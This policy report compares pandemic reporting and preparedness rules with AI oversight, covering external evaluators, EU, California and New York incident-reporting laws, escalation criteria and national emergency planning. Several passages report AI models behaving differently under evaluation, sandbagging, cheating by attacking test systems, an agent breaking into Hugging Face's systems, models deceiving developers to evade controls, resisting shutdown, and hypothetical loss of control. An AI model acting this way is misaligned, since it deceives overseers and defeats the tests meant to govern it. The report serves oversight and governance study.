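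On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the pilot did not do so, but still welcomed it because the assessors were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in. Researchers who spoke to NPR thought the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI says the programme fulfils commitments it made under a White House accord, and Altman said that outside opinions on safety would become increasingly important.

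Apollo used its right to speak almost at once. By 4 December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models might act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did. A complaint like this is valuable because the public might otherwise take an inconclusive report as reassuring.

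Earlier reviews show that the terms agreed with a company can affect what the reviewer publishes. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing a model that anyone could download, and recommended clearer criteria for the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. OpenAI then asked METR to delete a comparison with an unpublished draft from its discussion of how OpenAI had responded. METR (2025) disclosed the request and says that this did not change its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, and any participant could withdraw at any time and redact non-public information about itself. METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

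Farmers also have reasons to hide a sick flock, which is partly why many governments compensate them for the birds they must kill. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability gets no compensation for delaying its product. A resident inspector with legal powers would at least make the finding harder to hide. The assessors of 2026 have no such powers, though they probably understand the models better than most government inspectors would.

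### What a test can miss

Unlike a virus, an AI model might behave better when it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI found in joint research that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Good test results can be hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with extremely difficult tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, a later model, never did. Astra may be better behaved or better at noticing a trap, and the score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe the test conditions, not normal use. When it finds that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming,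 its policy is to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It says outsiders would need to see how the company uses a model internally and how it responds to worrying behaviour. By OpenAI's account, outsiders already have some access before a model is finished. It wrote in 2025 that it had supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and that the outside teams apply their own methods.

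Tests also detect only the dangers that someone chose to test for. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of human control would be hard to fit into those criteria. Even a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown is only a research topic in the 2025 framework, because OpenAI thought the ways it could cause severe harm were not yet well enough understood. If Astra's most dangerous ability had been of this kind, OpenAI would have had no High or Critical threshold to compare it with.

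OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that society as a whole has to deal with it and that OpenAI's own usage rules cover political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has a part to play but did not think this excused OpenAI from testing. He recalled that the first version had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

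Even when two companies test for the same danger, their warnings may mean different things. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical, Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure about Astra but complains that outsiders can't tell how "Critical" compares with another developer's threshold. Mengesha adds that crossing a company's threshold mainly sets off internal procedures. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as Zhang and colleagues note. However, a company can follow its own framework and still use a threshold that its competitors would consider reckless.

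Outside testers could apply the same measure to every developer. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government tested fifteen code-writing models from three developers and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Testers can also keep their questions secret so that companies can't train their models to pass. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to compare the two companies' standards, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

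## Rules for reporting outbreaks and AI incidents

OpenAI chose to announce in August 2026 that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold. The IHR, by contrast, require a government to tell the WHO when it finds a new strain of flu in a patient. The European Union, California and New York have now written reporting duties for AI developers, which differ from the health rules mainly in how much harm must happen before a report is required.

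### How a country reports an outbreak

Every country that has accepted the IHR designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. In the United Kingdom, this is the UK Health Security Agency. The government's protocol for the agency, *International Health Regulations 2005*, describes how events are reported. The public health body for the affected area contacts the agency, which assesses the event with its disease experts. If the event qualifies, the agency drafts a notice, gets the health ministry's approval and sends it to the WHO. No other British body should write to the WHO about such events.

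Officials decide whether an event qualifies with a one-page flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces. Four diseases skip its questions: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human flu of a new subtype, and SARS, the severe respiratory disease that spread in 2003. A country must report even a single case, whatever the context, as WHO's *IHR Brief 2* explains. For any other event, officials answer four questions:

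1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of an event that meets any two of four criteria: its public health impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions. Suppose a hospital near an international airport has nine patients with the same severe pneumonia, which the laboratory can't identify. The country has to report the illness before anybody knows what it is, because it is unusual and could easily spread to other countries.

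The guidance attached to the questions sets a fairly low threshold. The impact can count as serious even if few or no people have fallen ill, and the regulations define an "event" to include an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. The guidance treats requests for information from foreign officials or international media as one sign of coming travel or trade restrictions.

Countries must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. National officials should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so if everyone follows the rules, the WHO hears within about three days of those officials receiving a report. Longer delays tend to happen earlier, when clinic staff don't recognise an outbreak or a local official avoids looking into it.

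The WHO can ask a country to verify a report from another source, such as a newspaper, without waiting for the country to notify it. The country must send an initial reply within 24 hours. Governments should also tell the WHO when infected travellers or contaminated goods reach them from abroad. If a country turns down the WHO's help in assessing the risk, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough. Until the 2024 amendments, it was only allowed to do so. The WHO still can't fine the country or send in inspectors uninvited.

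Most of this information is routine. In an average month, the WHO scans 60,000 pieces of information and identifies 1,000 relevant signals and 35 new events (WHO, 2023). Countries reported nearly 5,000 events from 2007 to 2022, or roughly 300 a year, and the WHO declared an international emergency only seven times in that period.

### Why governments hide outbreaks

Reporting an outbreak harms a country almost at once. Tourists cancel trips, importers turn away its food, and other governments may close their borders. Most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, who get time to prepare.

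China's handling of SARS is the best-known case of delay. The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002, but the government did not report the outbreak to the WHO until 11 February 2003. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Officials also understated the outbreak in Beijing. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 cases to more than 300, and the health minister and the mayor lost their posts. The IHR at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had not broken any reporting rule. In 2005, largely in response to SARS, governments adopted the much broader rules described above.

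South Africa followed those rules and faced travel restrictions as a result. On 24 November 2021 it reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which the WHO named Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

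The IHR offer reporting countries some protection. The WHO generally doesn't circulate a country's report widely among other governments until it has, for instance, confirmed international spread or declared an emergency. But this can't keep an alarming variant secret for long, and the regulations don't compensate a country for lost trade.

An AI developer that reports an accident may also lose customers, and it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Rivals lose nothing by keeping quiet about their own accidents. However, a government has far more power over a company than the WHO has over China. It can demand documents, fine the company and, in principle, take its product off the market. AI incident reporting could therefore work better than outbreak reporting if the law requires companies to report the right events.

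### What AI developers must report

These are the main duties as of December 2026, with the IHR for comparison.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHR | One case of four listed diseases, or any event that meets two of four criteria | Government to the WHO | 24 hours after assessment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (applies from December 2027) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
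| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer of a powerful general-purpose model to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

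One of the EU's two sets of reporting duties applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act requires them to report serious incidents. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The same reform made the AI Office the sole supervisor of any AI system whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). OpenAI, for example, should therefore deal mostly with one regulator about ChatGPT and the model behind it.

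The rules for the models themselves already apply. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It then provides updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Signatories should also watch the news, research papers and incident databases for harms involving their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that doesn't sign the code can show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying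 rules since 2 August 2026.

California's law is narrower. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.
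- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

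New York copied California's four definitions into the final RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, but set a much shorter deadline. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its formal verdict. The IHR are weaker on this point because their 24 hours begin only when a government has finished its assessment.

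An earlier version of New York's bill, which lawmakers passed in June 2025, would have covered more incidents. It required developers to alert the state attorney general within 72 hours if someone stole a model, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The final version dropped that duty and aligned key definitions with California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

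Apart from the deception clause, all the American triggers require somebody to get hurt or an enormous loss of property. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in 2026. California would have required a report of such a break-in only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Under the IHR, a health ministry must report a stolen vial of smallpox even if nobody has been hurt.

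### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether escalation criteria, the written tests that decide whether an event goes to a higher authority, pick up the incidents they should. They took common features from the rules for health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields, and turned them into eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

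1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, put it out of scope?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached the top two of five levels of severity?
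6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

An incident can have one of three outcomes: "escalate" if governments need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. The researchers then worked through ten incidents, most of them from the AI Incident Database, asking at each step what evidence would have been available.

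| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage; users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent; large numbers of ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis; Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news; a linked network planted propaganda for chatbots to absorb |
| Alert | Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a site for AI agents; an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
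| Discard | Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; the Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets; OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people designed and applied the criteria, and there was no independent record of the right answers. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although the third criterion, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention cyberattacks. The paper also gives two accounts of the Grok images and the ChatGPT users. In one, both reached the required severity once the researchers assessed the individual harms together. In the other, neither got past level three of five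 in any single category of harm, so the higher rating seems to have depended on someone's judgement.

The International Health Regulations (IHR) apply to an outbreak "irrespective of origin or source", so an outbreak caused by a biological weapon falls under the same rules as a natural one. An AI incident reporting system would need similarly broad coverage, because leaving out military AI would miss some of the most dangerous systems.

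The most useful part of the paper identifies four design patterns that make existing rules miss serious incidents.

A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next, because any harm would happen outside the developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues want such events reported at once when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They base this on the four diseases that countries must always report. The analogy is a little loose, because a case of smallpox already involves a sick person. The IHR's broad definition of an "event" is probably a better precedent, since it covers dangers that have made nobody ill.

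Regulators can miss an emergency if they judge each incident alone. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but a regulator who assessed each image separately might rate it as a moderate harm. The EU's DORA rules require banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause. The AI Act and SB 53 have no such requirement.

The AI Act counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, but an engineer has no practical way to tell from server logs when that has happened. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls short. However, one bodily injury is enough if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control. DORA uses several moderate thresholds,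 such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no start or end date, and it constantly crosses borders. A reporting rule designed for single events would either exclude it or keep an alert in force permanently.

The paper proposes addressing this last problem with tolerance-based monitoring, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set limit. AI developers would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then report when the rate rose too far above its usual level. If the usual rate were 0.07 per cent and the limit 0.09 (an invented figure), a rise to 0.10 would require a report even if nobody could identify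 a specific victim.

The method depends heavily on who sets the baseline. Half a million people in distress would count as normal, and a company could double both its users and the number in distress without exceeding the limit. A slow rise could also escape notice if the company kept updating its baseline. Gomez and colleagues accept that reliable baselines will need long data collection, probably across several companies, and warn that developers will otherwise set their own.

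### A theft with no known victim

A hypothetical theft shows how far the rules diverge. A California company finds that a hacker has copied the weights of its newest frontier model to a server abroad and can now run the model without the company's safeguards. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations doesn't cover software, but its four questions can easily be adapted to the theft of an AI model. The potential impact is serious, which is enough for a yes under the health guidance even when there are no cases. The theft is also unusual, and the stolen file has crossed a border. Only two yes answers are needed to require a report, so the fourth question, whether other countries might restrict trade, would not change the result. A government following these rules would notify an international body within 24 hours of its assessment.

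SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the theft, because it hasn't caused death or bodily injury, no catastrophe has occurred, and the thief was a human, not a deceptive model. If somebody later used the stolen model to injure people, the company would have to report this within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if more lives were in immediate danger. Gomez and colleagues slightly understate the gap because they quote the law's definition for whistleblowers, which also counts property damage from a theft, instead of the definition for developers' reports, which doesn't.

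The same will be true under New York's law from January. The European code lists the theft of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company would have five days to report it if it has signed the code. This makes the voluntary code stricter on this point than either American law.

The eight criteria are meant to escalate the theft immediately, since leaked weights are on the list of immediate triggers. But an incident reaches that list only if it passes the first test, which is whether AI helped cause it. The stolen model played no part in its own theft, so the framework, read strictly, would exclude one of the events it is most meant to catch. The alleged ricin plot was similarly excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Checking the immediate triggers first would fix the problem for the theft. The ricin case is harder to fix because investigators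 rarely know at the start whether a suspect used a chatbot.

### Compulsory and confidential reporting

Should the law compel companies to report, or should it encourage them with promises of confidentiality? Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and describe each system by seven choices:

- whether it exists to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
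- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

A reporting system's purpose affects most of its other design choices. A regulator who wants to learn why systems fail needs people to admit mistakes, and people will admit fewer if an admission can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems serve both learning and enforcement, and suggest building a separate system for each.

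SB 53 combines confidentiality with penalties. Its reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. This resembles how the WHO treats a country's notice of an outbreak. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, so a company's honest account of an incident could be evidence against it. The fine is small for a large developer, which the law defines as one with more than $500 million in revenue, but the lawsuits that might follow could cost much more.

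A purely voluntary system would have a worse problem because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most kinds of AI incident and have the least reason to share it. Hospitals see the patients in an outbreak and newspapers report rumours of it, but people outside an AI company may never learn that a model tried to escape its controls. A company also has little reason to report first if it expects its competitors to stay silent.

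Reporting should probably be compulsory for a short list of grave events, whether or not anyone has been hurt, with a confidential voluntary channel for everything else. The list would include stolen model weights, serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control of a model. The voluntary channel would collect near misses, which no binding AI rule requires anyone to report. Anyone who conceals a listed event should be fined, but the people who run the voluntary channel should have no power to impose fines.

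In American aviation, airlines must report accidents, and pilots can describe their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Wei and Heim count at least eight further voluntary programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration for staff groups including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians.

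Confidentiality would be harder to promise in AI. The United States has many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, and a report about a new model's strange behaviour could identify the company even with its name removed. A channel for individual employees might work better than one for companies, because each developer has a large staff. SB 53 partly provides such a channel by requiring large developers to let certain employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and it protects those who go to the attorney general. These protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a copy of the weights had gone missing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

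## National emergency plans, drills and response offices

After COVID-19, Congress established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the White House and gave it part of the responsibility for deciding how the United States responds to disease emergencies. Officials would face similar decisions about AI if, for example, a company reported that somebody had stolen its most powerful model. In 2024, Akash Wasil proposed that the government build something similar to OPPR for AI.

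### The White House pandemic office

Under the U.S. Code, the director's main job is to advise the White House on preparing for and responding to pandemics and other biological threats to national security. Wasil wanted an AI office with similar duties, including running drills and clarifying which agency is responsible for what. In the Georgetown Security Studies Review, he pointed out that President Biden's executive order left it unclear whether any agency had to examine AI systems that might escape human control, or the commercial race that makes such systems more likely.

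Agencies often can't settle among themselves who should be in charge. "Somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge", a former official says in NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. The White House pandemic office did this for a while. It coordinated responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, helped replenish the national stockpile, and mapped federal spending on drugs and vaccines to find gaps, according to one of its former leaders in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. It also wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks.

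The White House pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS, or more than 20 experts, according to its former leader. Six remained when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and all of them had left by the end of June. News reports named the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker as the new director, but the former leader says Parker only worked for the National Security Council. Parker resigned that July, and the office was empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration lent it one health department official, Sara Brenner. On 30 November, the health secretary announced that Brenner would become acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). It is unclear who, if anyone, now runs the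 pandemic office.

The White House says three of its policy councils share the work of pandemic preparedness. The pandemic playbook went to the National Security Council, but NOTUS found it unclear whether the administration has used it since. In July 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested government records to find out which pandemic plans are in force.

This history weakens the case for copying the office. Wasil valued its direct access to the President, but that access also makes the office dependent on the President's interest in it. The U.S. Code lets the director hire up to 25 people, but that limit doesn't prevent an administration from leaving the office empty. The office's former leader argues, however, that the administration has a legal duty to maintain it. An AI unit inside an established agency would probably be harder to empty, but it would have less power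 to settle disputes between departments.

Efforts to prevent pandemics also suffered. In 2025 Trump halted research that could make pathogens more dangerous and gave his science office up to 180 days to write new rules. The office still had not issued them in July 2026, and a former official blamed turnover among the staff who handle such questions.

### Three American scenarios

In a 2024 study, Wasil and colleagues wrote a plausible story for each of three scenarios, listed ways to detect and respond to each emergency, and looked for gaps.

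The stories rest on five assumptions: AI progress may speed up sharply once AI can do AI research, dangerous abilities may appear along with useful ones, the most powerful systems may pursue goals of their own, control techniques may lag behind, and developers may be unable to choose those goals. The researchers concede that some of the threats become much less likely if all five are false, but they think the government should prepare if even some are true.

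In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's earlier model has already made its research two to three times faster, and a new one makes it ten times faster. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but managers refuse because they expect a less careful competitor to catch up. Within days or months, nobody fully understands the experiments. By then, earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the safeguards.

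In the study's plan for the first 48 hours, the government halts development of the system, secures its weights, and calls a meeting of AI and national security experts. The researchers speculate that the government might then take over the most dangerous AI development and seek an agreement with China. To halt a private company's work within two days, officials need the company's cooperation or a legal power that they have checked in advance.

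In the second scenario, a more responsible company decides to pause until it has better safeguards. A foreign government steals the model with an insider's help and continues the work without those safeguards. Most of the study's measures apply before the theft, because nobody can recall a copied file. They include tighter security at the data centre, diplomacy with the suspected attacker, and operations to disrupt the attacker's hackers.

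The third scenario involves a model that anyone can download. Users find a way round the developer's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Here, too, the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have.

Most of the gaps were basic. Government testers depended on companies to give them access voluntarily. The executive order required companies to share the results of safety tests but did not require them to run any. The National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risks.

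Three of the ten recommendations concern interviews, hotlines and inspectors. The others would change how the government works. The researchers want a dedicated unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers. They also want written emergency plans that specify which events activate them. Officials would test the plans in regular drills and revise them afterwards. Agencies would get clearer responsibilities and more expertise. The government would also require developers to secure their models before the models become dangerous, and agree with other countries on prohibited uses and emergency communications.

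### China's four phases

China already has a general system for emergencies into which officials can fit AI. It dates from the early 2000s, and its name, "One Plan, Three Systems", refers to a set of emergency plans and to the institutions, procedures and laws that support them. The emergency law divides the work into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what each could involve for AI:

| Phase | Possible measures for AI |
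|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers decide which safeguards each dangerous ability will require, and set up channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious use; cloud companies look for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Developers restrict or suspend a dangerous model and fix the fault |
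| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators find out what failed without assigning blame; staff rehearse past incidents |

In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI that follow these phases. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Chinese AI rules still mostly concern prohibited content and ordinary security.

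Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies would fill the gap in the first two phases. For prevention and preparedness, a developer writes down which safeguards a model must have if, for example, it can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Regular tests for that ability then provide the early warning. The paper compares these tests to China's earthquake monitoring, but the tests can give earlier warning. Earthquake warnings usually come seconds before the shaking, after the fault has slipped, whereas a test can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

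The proposal would need few new institutions. Developers of many public-facing models must already register them, and a national standard lists documents they should keep and 31 risks they should test for. Regulators could add a safety policy and catastrophic risks to those lists. A February 2024 draft of the standard warned developers about AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons.

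Voluntary promises have produced less. By December 2025, eight of the 20 signatories to a pledge from a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published the safety frameworks they promised, including all three Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such policies into law. They acknowledge that the policies do little for the last two phases, when officials are already dealing with a disaster.

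### Planning around abilities

A government can't write a detailed plan for every AI disaster, so it usually ranks threats by likelihood and impact, then prepares for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues (August 2026) think this method fails for AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods well enough.

The ranking is very sensitive to the estimated probability of a disaster. Suppose an AI disaster would kill a million people. With an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, compared with roughly 1,600 on Britain's roads. With a probability of 1 in a million, it is one death a year. Experts on AI disagree by margins of this size about when powerful systems will arrive. The United Kingdom's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers rarer than once in 100,000 years, which could exclude some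 of the worst AI scenarios.

Ranking threats by likelihood can leave a country unprepared even when the likelihoods are right. The British officials who ranked influenza first may have been correct that it was the most likely pandemic, but the country still had to face COVID-19. Mass testing would have been useful against either disease, and planners might have given it more weight if they had started by asking which capabilities many different outbreaks would require.

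Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to four classes of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that come to mind most easily, they describe each class with three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, they ask whether a few actors or many have the dangerous AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. They look for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations of answers and, if several fit, choose the most severe. The other classes use questions such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human approved the decisive action.

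The United States once took a similar but less careful approach, deriving a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios. Because 12 of them involved terrorism, the list leaned heavily toward it. The American list and the British-style ranking share a weakness, since a country's ability to respond to an unlikely disaster depends on which disasters its planners thought likely.

The researchers define 65 abilities, each combining an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". They use five criteria to rate an ability in a given scenario.

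| Criterion | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this ability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Negligible, partial or major |
| Externalities | How much harm would its use cause? | Low, significant or severe |

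The yes-or-no criteria determine whether the raters answer the other questions. If an ability isn't applicable, they leave the rest blank. A government can then filter the ratings according to its priorities. One filter selects "no-regret" abilities, which are applicable, at least partly effective, and have less than severe side effects. Cutting off the computers that run an escaped model might pass this filter even if it interrupted some hospital services. It would fail a stricter "do-no-harm" filter, which allows only financial and operational costs. The method doesn't add the ratings into one score, so a measure's high effectiveness can't obscure its very high cost.

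### What the pilot found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice. Getting government institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, which suggests that a government could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But coordination seldom decided the outcome by itself. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed AI system.

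A government would need to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what officials could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36 per cent. For biological threats it was 38 per cent, because governments already have institutions for disease. The method assumes a generally competent government. The United States may not meet that standard, since its pandemic office stood empty for about a year.

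Some loss-of-control scenarios made 12 of the 13 abilities indispensable at once, so the whole response may fail if one is missing. Suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of getting each ability right, and that failures are independent (both invented assumptions). Its chance of getting all 12 right is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, the chance is only about 89 per cent. A badly run government would probably fail at several abilities together, so the real odds could differ a good deal.

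Twelve is the maximum, though, and needs varied as much within a class of threat as between classes. The finding is also in tension with the advice to begin with coordination, because a government that built only its coordination would still fail in the most demanding scenarios. Starting with coordination is sensible mainly because it helps with so many other emergencies.

Mengesha and colleagues call their pilot's assessments underpowered and say they don't hold the results strongly. The same small team collected the scenarios and assigned the ratings, many of which are informed guesses about things no government has done. Nearly all the abilities proved indispensable, which is less surprising if the team began with the ones that seemed most important. The paper also gives the size of its scenario library as 28 in one place and 29 in another, though four classes with eight combinations each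 should give 32. The idea of planning around abilities doesn't depend on these numbers, but they are too uncertain to use for setting a budget.

### A registry of "if-then" plans

Even if a government has every ability on the list, the companies it relies on may have made incompatible plans. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose such conflicts early. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger their response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

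Suppose a developer plans to rely on its cloud provider to spot unusual activity by an escaped model, while the provider plans to act when the developer sends a list of suspicious accounts. Each plan looks reasonable, but together they leave both companies waiting. The authority could compare the filings and ask the companies to decide who acts first. After drills and real incidents showed which plans worked, the authority would update the scenarios.

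Mengesha argues that companies will spend too little on these plans because everyone shares the benefit. Suppose an emergency team costs a developer $10 million and prevents an expected $50 million of harm, of which the developer would bear only $2 million (invented figures). Society as a whole gains $40 million, but the developer loses $8 million. Companies also earn more by releasing products quickly, and vague commitments leave them more freedom in dealing with regulators and competitors. Maintaining a plan requires people and data every year, even if there is never an emergency.

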